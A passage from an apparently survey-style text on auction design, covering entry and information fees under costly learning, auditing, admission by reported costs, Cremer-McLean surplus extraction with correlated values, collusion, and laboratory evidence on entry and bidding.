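while welfare depends on r. For r uniform on [0,1] the virtual scale is 2r. In the example the seller should treat a learning cost of r/2 as though it were r, and let a bidder learn only if r ≤ (1 − q)/2, which gives the cutoff of 1/3.

If the seller knew r, the extra term would disappear, and so would the conflict. The seller could charge 1/2 − r/2 to each bidder who learns and 1/4 to every other bidder, let them choose freely whether to learn, and collect the full 1.25. Theorem 1's conclusion is therefore correct in this example when learning costs are public.

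### Auditing

*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* also considers a seller who can check bidders' reports at a cost. In the first case the seller audits experiments. Suppose a bidder gains Φ before the fee if she complies, Ψ if she secretly runs a forbidden experiment, and P if an audit catches her. She complies if the probability of an audit is at least

(Ψ − Φ)/(Ψ − P).

The seller can audit less often when penalties are heavier. With Φ = 0.3 and Ψ = 0.4, it must audit 25% of the time if it can only take away the bidder's gains (P = 0), but 10% of the time if a penalty leaves her with a payoff of −0.6.

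In the second case the seller can verify experiments for free and audits r. It can now charge low-cost bidders more. In the 0-or-2 example, a bidder with r = 0 would owe 1/2 if she were honest and 1/4 if she claimed a cost scale above 1/2. If an audit that catches her leaves her with a loss of 1, the seller must check such claims 20% of the time:

0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

Full extraction then yields 1.25 minus the cost of the audits, which is more than the 1.167 from a learning fee only if audits are cheap enough. The paper keeps its original fee formula and subtracts the cost of auditing. A seller might do better by narrowing the gap between the fees, since a smaller gap gives bidders less reason to lie and reduces the number of audits.

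In the last case, the seller cannot verify anything. A bidder would report whatever had the lowest fee and then run any experiment she liked, so the fee must be the same for everyone. The highest fee at which every bidder still participates equals the smallest gain of any type. In the example, this is the flat fee of 1/4.

### Deciding who learns after hearing every cost

So far each bidder's learning has depended only on her own cost. The seller can do better by comparing the costs of all bidders, as Lu and Ye (2013) show in *Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information Acquisition Costs*. In their model, each potential bidder knows what it would cost her to learn her value, and reports that cost to the seller. The seller then decides whom to admit and what each must pay, and only those admitted learn their values and take part in an auction.

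As in Ozbek's Lemma 1, they find that the auction itself should be efficient, with no reserve price above the seller's own value. Bidders keep a rent because their costs are private. Values are independent of costs, so distorting the auction would not reduce this rent, and the seller instead reduces it by restricting admission. To maximise the surplus, the seller admits bidders in order of cost, lowest first, as long as the next bidder adds more to the winner's expected value than her cost. To maximise revenue, the seller does the same using virtual costs, which are higher than actual costs, and so admits fewer bidders than is efficient.

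Suppose values and costs are both uniform on [0,1], so successive bidders again add 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 to the winner's expected value. Three potential bidders have costs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Efficiency requires admitting the first two, but the second has a virtual cost of 0.20, which is more than 1/6, so the revenue-maximising seller admits only the first.

| | Efficient admission | Revenue-maximising admission |
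|---|---|---|
| Bidders admitted | 2 | 1 |
| Payment for admission | 0 | 0.40 |
| Expected auction revenue | 0.333 | 0 |
| Surplus after costs | 0.517 | 0.450 |

The lone bidder pays 0.40 because she would not have been admitted if her cost had been above 0.10, and a bidder with a cost of 0.10 would gain 0.40 from being admitted alone. Her report affects whether she is admitted but not what she pays, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, as in a second-price auction. With efficient admission, neither bidder pays, because nobody else would be worth admitting in place of either one.

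With two potential bidders and the same distributions, revenue-maximising admission raises expected revenue from 0.040 to 0.115 and lowers expected surplus from 0.210 to 0.167.

The seller could also auction the right to enter, but only some formats work. Lu and Ye show that an all-pay auction works, with every applicant paying her bid whether or not the seller admits her. Bids then fall steadily as costs rise, so the seller can work out each cost from the bid. In a uniform-price auction, all entrants pay the highest rejected bid, and an applicant bids what she would gain as the last one admitted. In the example, a bidder with a cost of 0.30 would be last only if she were alone, so she bids 0.20. A bidder with a cost of 0.16 could be the second of two, where she would gain less than 0.01, so she bids less than 0.01. The bidder with the lower cost therefore bids less, and the seller cannot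 rank the costs correctly. Fixing the number of places in advance solves this problem but loses the advantage of letting that number depend on the costs. In an earlier version of the paper, *Efficient and Optimal Selling Mechanisms with Private Information Acquisition Costs* (2010), Lu and Ye note that the optimal scheme also earns more than letting every bidder below some cost threshold enter.

The same approach improves on both schemes in the 0-or-2 example. Once one bidder learns, the other gains nothing by learning too, so only the bidder with the lower r should learn. The seller charges each bidder 1/2 to enter, asks for her r, and has the one with the lower r learn. The seller pays that bidder what learning would have cost her rival. The entry fees bring in 1, the auction brings in 1/2 on average, and the payment to the learner averages 1/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1.167, and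 expected welfare is 1.333.

This efficient scheme still does not maximise revenue. The first bidder to learn adds 1/2 to the surplus, and her virtual learning cost is r, so to maximise revenue the seller should let nobody learn when both cost scales are above 1/2. This raises revenue to 1.208 and lowers welfare to 1.292.

| Who learns | Expected revenue | Welfare | Bidders' total gain | Must the seller see who learns? |
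|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who wishes (r up to 1/2) | 1.125 | 1.250 | 0.125 | No |
| Anyone who pays 1/6 extra (r up to 1/3) | 1.167 | 1.222 | 0.056 | Yes |
| The bidder with the lower r | 1.167 | 1.333 | 0.167 | No |
| The bidder with the lower r, if it is at most 1/2 | 1.208 | 1.292 | 0.083 | Yes |

The third scheme needs no monitoring, because the bidder told to learn gains 1/2 from learning and never spends more than that on it, while her rival would gain nothing by learning in secret. A seller who cannot observe learning can therefore earn as much as one who charges for it, provided bidders follow the seller's public choice of who should learn.

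### When bidders' first impressions are private too

In Lu and Ye's model, and in the 0-or-2 example, bidders start with private costs but no private information about their values. In his 2026 paper, Ozbek gives bidders both kinds of private information. A bidder's value is either a or b, and she privately knows her cost scale r and her prior s, the probability that her value is b. Expected revenue is the winner's expected value for the good, minus virtual learning costs, minus a rent that depends on bidders' priors.

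Lemma 1 no longer holds here, because the two papers define an experiment differently. In the 2025 paper, an experiment is a distribution of estimates, which is the same for anyone who registers it. An honest bidder and a liar who register the same experiment therefore expect the same gain from any auction, so if the auction changes, one change in the fee compensates both. In the 2026 paper, an experiment is a test whose results depend on who takes it. An optimist who claims to be a pessimist gets good news more often than a real pessimist would, so changing the auction affects the two differently, and no single change in the fee can compensate both. The seller may want to distort the auction to make the lie less attractive.

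Ozbek illustrates this with two bidders who value the good at 0 or 1. Each has a low prior of 1/5 or a high prior of 2/5, with equal probability, and r is uniform on [0,1]. A test is positive with probability 6/7 if the value is 1, and 1/7 if it is 0. The test costs r/245, at most about 0.004. The table gives a bidder's estimate after the test and an adjusted value, which subtracts the rent that serving her creates for bidders with high priors.

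| Prior and test result | Probability | Estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, negative | 5/14 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| High, negative | 4/14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Low, positive | 2/14 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| High, positive | 3/14 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The figure is negative because serving a bidder with a low prior after a negative result creates less value than it adds to what a bidder with a high prior could gain by claiming a low one. A bidder with a low prior gets a negative result with probability 25/35. Serving her in those cases creates value of 1/35 on average but adds at least 4/35 to that potential gain. Since the two priors are equally likely, the seller loses 3/35 overall, or 0.12 each time it serves such a bidder.

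If both bidders take the test, the best auction for the seller awards the good to the bidder with the higher adjusted value, and the seller keeps it if neither value is positive. Adjusted values rank the bidders in the same order as their estimates, so value is lost only when both bidders have low priors and negative results. This happens with probability 25/196, or about 13%, and the lost value averages 0.005. Revenue is 19/49, while efficient allocation after the same tests earns at most 73/196, about 0.015 less.

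| Seller's policy | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| VCG auction with free bidding, best choice of tests | at most 0.3500 |
| Both take the test, second-price auction with a reserve of 0.6 | 0.3531 |
| Both take the test, efficient allocation | at most 0.3724 |
| Both take the test, best allocation | 0.3878 |
| Tests depend on reported costs as well | 0.3881 |

The first row is lower than the third because a bidder who lied about her prior can still bid her true estimate in the auction. In the third row she can report only a positive or negative result, and the seller calculates her estimate from the prior she claimed. Even a simple auction with a reserve price of 0.6, which fails to sell 41% of the time, earns slightly more than the VCG auction with free bidding.

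Letting the tests depend only on reported priors would not raise revenue above 19/49. Letting them depend on costs too raises it by 3/7840, or about 0.0004. In the scheme that achieves this, both bidders take the test if either has a low prior. If both have high priors, they both take it only when both cost scales are at most 1/2. Otherwise only one takes it. She gets the good if her result is positive; if not, her rival does. The gain is tiny because the test costs so little; distorting the allocation matters far more for revenue here.

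Other cases generally have no simple formula. The rents for different priors must satisfy inequalities much like those behind the chain-closure fee, and Ozbek now states explicitly that the total gain around any loop of misreports must not be positive. When there are finitely many priors and experiments, a seller can sort costs into categories and compute a nearly optimal scheme by linear programming. The error shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the categories.

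Who should acquire information also depends on buyers' private initial valuations. *Auctions with Dynamic Costly Information Acquisition* (Golrezaei and Nazerzadeh, 2017) finds that both the efficient and the revenue-maximising schemes encourage buyers with higher initial valuations to acquire more information, and leave some of the other buyers without additional information.

### What the seller must be able to verify

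A learning fee fails if bidders can avoid it by learning in secret. Suppose the seller in the 0-or-2 example charges 1/6 for entry and 1/6 for learning but cannot see who learns. Every bidder claims not to be learning, and those with r up to 1/2 learn anyway. The seller collects 0.625 from the auction and 0.333 from entry fees, or 0.958 in total, compared with 1.125 under the flat fee of 1/4.

Ozbek therefore assumes that the seller can make each bidder carry out the assigned experiment and prevent her from learning about her value in any other way. Bidders must also stay in the sale after a disappointing result. The paper's examples are company sales, where the seller controls much of the information. They include the AssetMark sale, with its data room, and the 2007 sale of Manor Care, in which potential buyers attended management presentations and investigated the company extensively before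 making final proposals.

A seller can decide who enters a data room and charge for access. It cannot as easily find out how carefully a bidder studies the documents, or whether she has commissioned her own report on the company's market. An information fee therefore suits facts that only the seller can provide. If bidders can learn much the same elsewhere, they will do so when the price of the data room is high, and the seller will lose the fee without reducing what they learn.

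Lu and Ye require less of the seller. It must exclude bidders it has not admitted, which it can do by refusing their bids. It must also prevent bidders from learning their values before admission, which the paper suggests is realistic when the seller tightly controls or monitors the data room. It does not have to force admitted bidders to investigate, because each expects to gain more from the auction than the investigation costs her.

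## Fees that depend on what rivals report

Once bidders know their values, a flat fee cannot collect the whole surplus. But if values are correlated, the seller can base each bidder's fee on her rivals' bids, so that bidders with different values expect to pay different amounts under the same rule. Two wine merchants in the same city, for example, tend to value a case of wine similarly, so a merchant with a high value expects her rival to bid high. If the seller charges each merchant more when her rival bids high, a merchant with a high value expects to pay a larger fee than one with a low value.

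*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which correlation lets a seller collect the full surplus, even when one buyer's information affects another's value. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows exactly when this is possible for a single good.

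### A charge the bidder cannot influence

The seller holds a second-price auction and then charges each bidder i an amount cᵢ that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Truthful bidding remains dominant, since a bidder's own report does not affect this charge. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, describe the charge as a lottery whose outcome depends only on the rivals' values. If Uᵢ(vᵢ) is what a bidder with value vᵢ expects to gain from the auction, the seller needs

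∑ Pr(v₋ᵢ | vᵢ) cᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(vᵢ)

for every possible vᵢ, where the sum runs over the rivals' possible values v₋ᵢ. Each type of bidder then expects to pay exactly her rent.

Suppose two bidders each value a good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values are equal with probability p. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 from the auction when her rival's value is 1, so her rent is 1 − p. A bidder with value 1 gains nothing. If x is the charge when the rival reports 2 and y the charge when the rival reports 1, the two equations are

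px + (1 − p)y = 1 − p and (1 − p)x + py = 0.

Their solution is x = p(1 − p)/(2p − 1) and y = −(1 − p)²/(2p − 1). When p is above 1/2, y is negative, so the seller pays the bidder if her rival reports 1. At p = 0.8, x is a charge of 4/15 and y is a payment to the bidder of 1/15.

| Her value | Rival's value | Probability, given her value | Gain from the auction | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
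| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.267 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.067 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.267 |

Both types break even on average. The good still goes to the bidder who values it most, and revenue rises from 1.4 to 1.6, which is the whole surplus. The formula also works for p below 1/2, where a high value makes a low rival bid more likely. The seller then charges a bidder when her rival reports 1 and pays her when the rival reports 2.

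The scheme satisfies the participation constraint at the interim stage, when each bidder knows her value and agrees to take part. But she loses money whenever her rival reports 2. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that the result relies on imposing the constraint only at this stage.

### What bidders' beliefs must look like

The equations have a solution for any set of rents if the types' beliefs about their rivals are linearly independent, meaning that no type's list of probabilities is a weighted sum of the other types' lists, even with negative weights allowed. The lists in the example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), meet this condition.

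A weaker condition is enough if the seller gives up dominant strategies and lets each bidder choose from a menu of bets on her rivals' reports. *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara, 2003) restates the result that full extraction is then possible if and only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, for any non-negative weights. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives a short proof. Under this condition, the seller can find a bet for each type that this type considers fair and every other type considers unfavourable. The seller adds the bet to a fixed fee equal to that type's rent and raises the stakes until no other type wants the contract.

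Suppose instead that three types think their rival will report a high value with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and have rents of 0, 0.25 and 1. Because 0.5 is midway between 0.2 and 0.8, the middle type's expected fee under any contract is the average of the other two types' expected fees. A contract meant for the middle type deters the other two only if they expect to pay at least 0 and 1 under it. The middle type then expects to pay at least 0.5, which is more than her rent. The seller therefore cannot collect exactly her 0.25 without attracting one of the other types.

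With infinitely many types, McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, found a corresponding condition under which the seller can reduce every type's rent below any positive amount. Lopomo and colleagues show that a finite menu of contracts is enough for this, but that taking all of the rent may be impossible even with an infinite menu. In their counterexample, no type's beliefs are an average of others' beliefs. Yet any bet that is fair to a certain type and favourable to nobody is also fair to some other type, so raising the stakes does not deter that other type from taking it.

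The seller can sometimes base fees on evidence other than rivals' bids. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) considers a seller who knows a fact that matters to a buyer and sets a price that depends on that fact. Buyers with different beliefs expect different prices from the same contract, so with enough correlation the seller can collect everything the information is worth to them. Mezzetti shows that the seller can also use reports made after the sale. When one bidder's information affects another's value, these reports let the seller collect the full surplus even if bidders' information is independent, provided that any profitable lie can be detected from the gains others report.

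### Large stakes and weak correlation

As p approaches 1/2, a bidder's value reveals less about her rival, so the seller needs larger charges to make the two types expect different costs.

| p | Charge if rival reports 2 | Payment if rival reports 1 | Revenue without the charge | Revenue with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.51 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 1.255 | 1.745 |
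| 0.501 | 125 | 124.5 | 1.251 | 1.750 |

At p = 0.51 the bidder stakes about 12 on her rival's report for a good worth at most 2. At p = 1/2 the method fails because both types have the same beliefs and so expect to pay the same charge, which cannot equal both 1/2 and 0. The seller can then earn at most 1.5 of the 1.75 surplus, for instance by offering the good at a price of 2. In theory, an almost undetectable correlation therefore raises revenue by about a sixth.

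Limits on losses remove this jump. Suppose the seller must keep truthful bidding dominant and no bidder may ever lose money. A bidder with value 2 who faces a report of 1 could also report 1 and win the tie half the time, for an average gain of 1/2. The seller can therefore charge her 1.5 instead of 1 when she reports 2. Revenue is then 1.5 for every p of at least 1/2, the most the seller can collect under these constraints. If bidders can lose up to 1, the seller can add bets to this auction and collect the full surplus of 1.7 at p = 0.6, but only 1.54 at p = 0.51.

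Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, credits Robert (1991) with the general result that revenue changes continuously with the distribution of values when bidders are risk averse or have limited liability. Nearly independent bidders therefore keep almost the same rents as independent ones. This objection is weaker when the correlation is strong. At p = 0.8, no bidder ever loses more than 0.267.

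### A seller who misjudges beliefs

The seller must also know how strongly values are correlated. Suppose it sets the charges for p = 0.51, but the bidders know that p is 0.52. A bidder with value 2, whom the seller most wants to attract, now expects to pay 0.735 in charges and gain only 0.48 from the auction, so she stays out. A bidder with value 1 expects to receive 0.245 from the seller, so she takes part.

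A seller could leave a margin for error by reducing all charges by a fixed amount. To keep every bidder participating when p may be off by 0.01 in either direction, the reduction must be 0.013 per bidder at p = 0.8, and the seller still earns 1.573 of the 1.6. At p = 0.51, the reduction must be 0.255, and revenue falls to 1.235, less than a second-price auction earns with no charge.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, reach a similar conclusion more generally. In their model the seller knows only a set of beliefs that each type might hold, and no type may expect a loss under any belief in its set. The seller extracts the full surplus if each type breaks even under at least one belief in its set. Full extraction remains possible when the sets are small but not when they are large. If the sets overlap enough, the seller can offer only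 a single contract, and under further conditions the best one is a fixed fee.

Past sales can help, even when they are too few to reveal the distribution. Suppose the seller knows only that p is 0.8 or 0.6, while the bidders know which. The seller has a record of both values from one earlier sale with the same p, which the bidders have not seen, and sets charges as follows:

| Values in the earlier sale | Rival reports 2 | Rival reports 1 |
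|---|---|---|
| Equal | Bidder receives 2/3 | Bidder pays 2/3 |
| Different | Bidder pays 4 | Bidder receives 3 |

If p is 0.8, a bidder whose rival reports 2 pays 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.267 on average, which is the right charge for that p. If p is 0.6, she pays 1.2 on average. That is also right, as are the average payments when the rival reports 1, so the seller collects the whole surplus in both cases without learning which p is true. Fu and colleagues prove that for any finite list of distributions that each permit full extraction, the number of samples required is one plus the number of distributions, minus the dimension of the space they span. If the distributions are linearly independent, one sample is enough, although telling them apart might take thousands.

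### Bidders with the same beliefs but different values

Neeman questions the assumption, in the condition on beliefs, that a bidder's beliefs reveal her value. The seller can charge a bidder her full rent only if they do. A merchant may know that the city's demand for wine is strong, and so expect a high bid from her rival, but have a full cellar and little use for more. She has the same beliefs as merchants who value the wine highly, but her rent is smaller. Any charge she will accept is too low to collect the full rent of those merchants.

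The cost to the seller depends on how common such bidders are. Suppose each of two bidders sees a good or bad sign about demand, and their signs agree with probability 0.8. After a bad sign, a bidder's value is always 1. After a good sign, it is 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. Bets can still make bidders reveal their signs at no cost to the seller. But when both signs are good, the bidders' values are independent, so the seller faces Myerson's problem again. Its best choice is to demand 2, which leaves the item unsold in 1% of these cases. Expected revenue is 1.572, and the expected surplus is 1.576. If the value after a good sign is equally likely to be 1 or 2, expected revenue is 1.3 and the expected surplus is 1.4.

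The losses can be much larger outside auctions. Neeman's main example is a public good that people pay for voluntarily and whose total cost grows with the size of the group. If beliefs do not determine values, the probability that the group can provide the good approaches zero as the group grows, even when each person's average value far exceeds the cost per person.

Economists disagree about whether such cases are typical. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, observe that full extraction is typical among distributions with a fixed, finite number of types, but argue that this result depends on using a family of distributions that excludes mixtures. If we mix a distribution in which beliefs determine values with one in which they do not, some types in the mixture will share beliefs but differ in value. Lopomo and colleagues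 report that Chen and Xiong (2013) reached the opposite conclusion with a different definition of "typical". Neither definition measures how often real bidders share beliefs but not values, which is what matters to a seller.

### Collusion

Because a bidder's report determines her rival's charge, two bidders can gain by coordinating. At p = 0.51, a bidder who reports 1 instead of 2 gives up at most 1 and makes her rival better off by 24.5. If both always report 1, the seller pays each of them 12 and gets only 1 for the good. At p = 0.8, the same agreement leaves the seller with 0.867, compared with 1 in a second-price auction without the charge.

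Neeman notes that Laffont and Martimort (2000) found that collusion, like limited liability, makes outcomes change continuously as values approach independence. A seller who meets the same bidders repeatedly has another defence against collusion. Larionov (2022), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, studies repeated first-price auctions in which values are independent and the bidders collude by all following the same strategy. The seller sets reserve prices and makes them less favourable in later auctions if anyone abstains. Bidders with low values then bid more than the good is worth to them to keep good terms for later auctions. As bidders become more patient, the seller's share approaches the whole surplus. The overpayment works like an entry fee for future auctions and doesn't require bidders' values to be correlated.

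### When bidders choose what to learn

So far bidders have known their values without effort. If a bidder must instead pay to learn her value, she can stay uninformed and bid 1.5. At p = 0.8, she then wins when her rival reports 1 and gains 0.1 on average before the charge. Her expected charge is also 0.1, so she breaks even without learning her value. If the seller reduces the charge to cover the cost of learning, she can keep the reduction and remain uninformed.

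The seller can give a bidder a reason to learn her value by tying each report, 1 or 2, to a bet on her rival's report. She receives λ/3 if the two reports match and pays 4λ/3 if they differ. On average, a bidder who knows her value breaks even on the bet if she reports it honestly and loses λ if she misreports. A bidder who does not know her value picks the wrong bet half the time, so she loses λ/2 on average. If λ is large enough, she prefers to find out her value.

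The same bets reward spying, because a bidder who discovers her rival's value can always choose the winning side and collect λ/3. Obara analyses an auction in which each bidder can do nothing, investigate her own value, or steal her rival's information at the same cost as investigating. Stealing is always wasteful, but full extraction fails when the good is valuable enough, because the bets needed to collect large rents make stealing too attractive. This can happen both when bidders ought to investigate and when they ought to do nothing.

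Spying is also a problem for the simpler charge, which does not depend on a bidder's own report. If a bidder can find out her rival's value before agreeing to take part, she stays away whenever that value is 2. The information is worth half the charge to her, or 0.133 at p = 0.8 and 6.25 at p = 0.51. It would be worth nothing in a second-price auction without the charge.

Obara extends the condition on beliefs to hidden actions in general. The beliefs of an honest bidder who acts as the seller wants must not be an average of the beliefs that other types, or bidders who act differently, could hold. With many possible actions, this condition often fails, and not only by coincidence. To fix this, Obara has bidders choose their actions at random, almost always taking the intended action but occasionally taking each of the others. Bidders then report both what they did and what they learned, so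 the seller can design a separate bet for each case. For almost all distributions, this lets the seller collect nearly the whole surplus.

Bikhchandani and Obara (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition*, show when full extraction is still possible without randomisation. Bidders secretly buy signals about an unknown fact that affects values. The seller needs "robust lotteries", which are bets that stay fair to an honest bidder and costly to a liar whatever further signals the bidder might buy, so extra information never helps her choose a better bet. Such bets exist for almost all joint distributions if the number of signal combinations a bidder could observe is no greater than the number her rivals could report. They also correct the excessive learning that arises when one bidder's information matters to others. But no bet with real stakes stays fair to a bidder who can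 learn exactly what her rivals will report, and Bikhchandani (2010) found that full extraction fails when bidders can buy information about each other's types.

Larionov, Pham, Yamashita and Zhu avoid the problem by having bidders gather information that is useless to each of them alone. For example, suppose an oil field's quality is a whole number q from 0 to 4, and r is a random whole number in the same range. Bidder i learns only the remainder when q + i × r is divided by 5. Every remainder is equally likely whatever q is, so she learns nothing about quality, but any two bidders' remainders together reveal it. If one of four bidders lies, the other three reports still imply the same quality, so the seller can identify the lie and ignore it. With three bidders, the seller can detect a lie but not tell who lied, so it must be able to fine everyone.

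The seller can then charge the field's full value when it is worth the same to all bidders. These signals cost nothing in the model because none is informative by itself. A real test drill costs money however the seller divides up the results, so the scheme deals with incentives more convincingly than with cost. Larionov and Yamashita study a setting with only one buyer, one seller and an intermediary who designs the trade. They find that full extraction is impossible there if the cost of information is proportional to how much uncertainty it removes.

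In Obara's model, the seller must announce the charges before bidders decide what to learn. If it waits until they have paid for information, it can set charges that take their whole gain without compensating them. Bidders who expect this choose the cheapest action, which usually means learning nothing. Obara also points out that if bidders have private values and sign a binding contract before they act, an early entry fee is enough, whether or not values are correlated, and the seller doesn't need charges that depend on rivals' reports.

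## Laboratory and field evidence

The theory assumes that people enter an auction when they expect to gain from it, bid their values, buy information only when it is worth its cost, and will pay up to their expected gain for the right to bid. Economists test these assumptions in laboratories, where the experimenter assigns each participant a value for a fictitious good and pays her what she earns. The experiments below test parts of the theory, but none charges uninformed bidders their whole expected gain before a VCG auction, offers the menu of a handicap auction, or measures what a seller gains from an information fee.

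### Who enters

Levin and Smith predict that potential bidders who are alike and cannot coordinate will each enter with the same probability. Smith and Levin (2001) found that entry in the laboratory fits this prediction better than an equilibrium in which certain bidders always enter and the rest never do. However, Palfrey and Pevnitskaya (2008) found that people who enter tend to be less risk averse than those who stay out, so an entry fee may keep out cautious people who would have valued the good highly.

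Ke, Kubitz and Liu (2026), in *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry*, compared three entry rules at two levels of entry cost. They recruited 360 students at a Chinese university, who played in groups of five. Each participant first saw a private signal between 0 and 100 and decided whether to enter. Entrants paid the entry cost, learned a further amount of 0, 100 or 200 that was the same for everybody, and bid in a second-price auction without a reserve price. The good was worth the sum of the two amounts, and a lone entrant got it free. The entry rules were:

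- **Open entry.** Anyone could enter.
- **Random cap.** At most two could enter, and the computer drew lots if more applied.
- **Indicative bidding.** At most two could enter, but applicants marked their interest as 1 or 2, and those who chose 2 had priority.

Each participant played under one rule, with an entry cost of 5 for ten rounds and then 25 for ten more. This gave 240 auctions for each combination of rule and cost. Because the higher cost always came second, its effects can't be separated from those of practice. The cost appears in the instructions as an "entry fee", and who receives the money makes no difference to a bidder. The results therefore also show how people respond to a fee they must pay when they have only a rough idea of the good's value.

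With open entry and a cost of 25, a participant should enter if her signal is above 62.6. At this cutoff she wins only if nobody else enters, because every other entrant has a higher signal. All four rivals stay out with probability 0.626⁴, or 0.154, and she then gains 62.6 + 100 − 25 = 137.6 on average. Otherwise she loses 25. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both about 21, so she is indifferent. A cap lowers the cutoff to 59.3, because the draw sometimes excludes her when she would have lost, which saves her the 25.

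Under open entry and the random cap, 76% to 83% of decisions matched the equilibrium, and mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Under indicative bidding, only 52% matched at the low cost and 53% at the high cost. Much of the difference comes from participants who were right to apply but chose the wrong number. If we count only whether they applied, the matches rise to 77% and 75%.

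At a cost of 25, nobody should choose 2, but participants chose it in 366 of 1,200 decisions. Priority matters only when there are other applicants, and even a participant with a signal of 100 beats a typical applicant by only about 20, which is less than the cost of entering. Participants also applied when they should not have in 17% of decisions, and did not apply when they should have in 7%. As a result, only 20% of these auctions had fewer than two entrants, compared with a predicted 37%.

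### Revenue and welfare

The table gives averages per auction, with predictions in brackets for the signals and values the computer actually drew. Welfare is revenue plus the bidders' total gain after entry costs.

| Entry cost | Entry rule | Revenue | Bidders' total gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Open entry | 156.3 (153.9) | 1.0 (14.5) | 157.2 (168.4) |
| 5 | Random cap | 140.8 (145.7) | 16.8 (20.9) | 157.5 (166.6) |
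| 5 | Indicative bidding | 149.0 (150.0) | 11.3 (21.3) | 160.3 (171.3) |
| 25 | Open entry | 107.1 (101.8) | 7.0 (24.2) | 114.1 (126.0) |
| 25 | Random cap | 105.0 (104.8) | 11.3 (17.6) | 116.3 (122.4) |
| 25 | Indicative bidding | 131.9 (106.8) | −8.3 (21.9) | 123.6 (128.7) |

After adjusting for the higher values that some groups happened to draw, Ke and colleagues find that at the low cost the random cap earned about 14 less than open entry and 11 less than indicative bidding. Open entry and indicative bidding did not differ significantly at that cost. At the high cost, indicative bidding earned about 25 more than open entry and 20 more than the random cap.

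In theory, a cap should raise revenue when entry is expensive, even without a fee. In the experiment, adjusted revenue was 5.7 higher under the random cap than under open entry, a difference well within the range of chance. The cap raised welfare by about 12, and indicative bidding raised it by a similar amount. This supports the argument that caps prevent wasteful entry, but a seller who wants a share of the saving may need to add the fee that Moreno and Wooders recommend, which the experiment did not include.

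To find out why the rules produced different results, Ke and colleagues simulated what each auction would have earned if the same people had applied but everyone had bid truthfully. At the high cost, people who did not apply under indicative bidding reduced the seller's revenue by 33, compared with a predicted 54. Failing to pick the strongest applicants reduced it by another 7.6, about the same as under the random cap. Indicative bidding thus earned more because more people took part, and at this cost it picked the strongest applicants no better than selecting at random.

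The seller's extra revenue came largely from the bidders, who together lost about 8 per auction. This estimate is imprecise, but if such losses persisted, real bidders would probably learn to apply less often or stop coming. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the seller's extra revenue would last.

### Bids above value

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, yet laboratory participants often bid more than their values. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, most bids were at or near the bidder's value, but the average bid exceeded it by 15% to 35%, depending on the rule and the entry cost. The three rules did not differ clearly in how bids compared with values.

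Overbidding had a smaller effect on revenue, which it appears to have raised by about 4% to 6% compared with the simulation that assumes truthful bids. The averages exaggerate the problem because they give small values a lot of weight. For example, a bid of 20 for a good worth 10 counts as overbidding by 100%. Also, an excessive bid affects revenue only if it sets the price or changes the winner.

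Bidders' gains matter more to a seller who wants to charge for entry. With open entry at the low cost, the five bidders together should in theory have gained 14.5, but they gained only 1.0. The seller received 2.3 of the difference, and the rest was lost because the wrong people entered or the bidder with the highest value did not win. A seller who based the fee on the theoretical gain would have charged bidders for profits they did not make.

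Predictions of bidders' gains may be more reliable in an open auction. Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon (2003), in *Bidder Preferences among Auction Institutions*, had pairs of students bid in an ascending auction, which with private values should produce the same outcome as a second-price auction. Winners gained 37.0 on average, close to the 37.4 that theory predicted for the values they had drawn. In sealed first-price auctions, winners gained 19.8 instead of the predicted 33.6 because they bid too much.

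### What people pay to enter

The same experiment comes close to testing an early fee. Each of 60 participants first practised both formats. In each later round, she chose a format before learning her value, a whole number from 0 to 100, and paid the entry fee whether she won or lost. When both formats cost 1.40, 39 participants always chose the ascending auction and only five chose the sealed auction more often than the ascending one.

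The fee for the preferred format then varied between 0.70 and 14, while the fee for the other format stayed at 1.40. Winners earned 17.24 more in the ascending auction than in the sealed auction, so someone who won half the time would earn 8.62 more on average and should have been willing to pay up to 10.02 to enter the ascending auction. The average participant switched to the sealed auction when the fee for the ascending auction reached 5.95. Fewer than 10 of the 60 participants would pay more than 10.02.

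Participants therefore gave up only about half of the extra profit for the format they preferred. Risk aversion could explain some of this, since the ascending auction's higher profits are also less certain. But Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon estimated each participant's risk aversion from their sealed bids and found that many were willing to pay more for the ascending auction than these estimates implied. They suggest that people dislike the effort of working out a sealed bid, or the regret of losing to a bid below their value. The estimates depend on the debatable assumption that only a tenth of a participant's cash balance counts as wealth, which they chose because it fitted the data best.

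The experiment does not show whether people would give up their entire expected gain, because the highest fee was 14, while a bidder who won half of her ascending auctions gained about 18.5 per auction before the fee. Participants also had to choose one of the two auctions and could not stay out.

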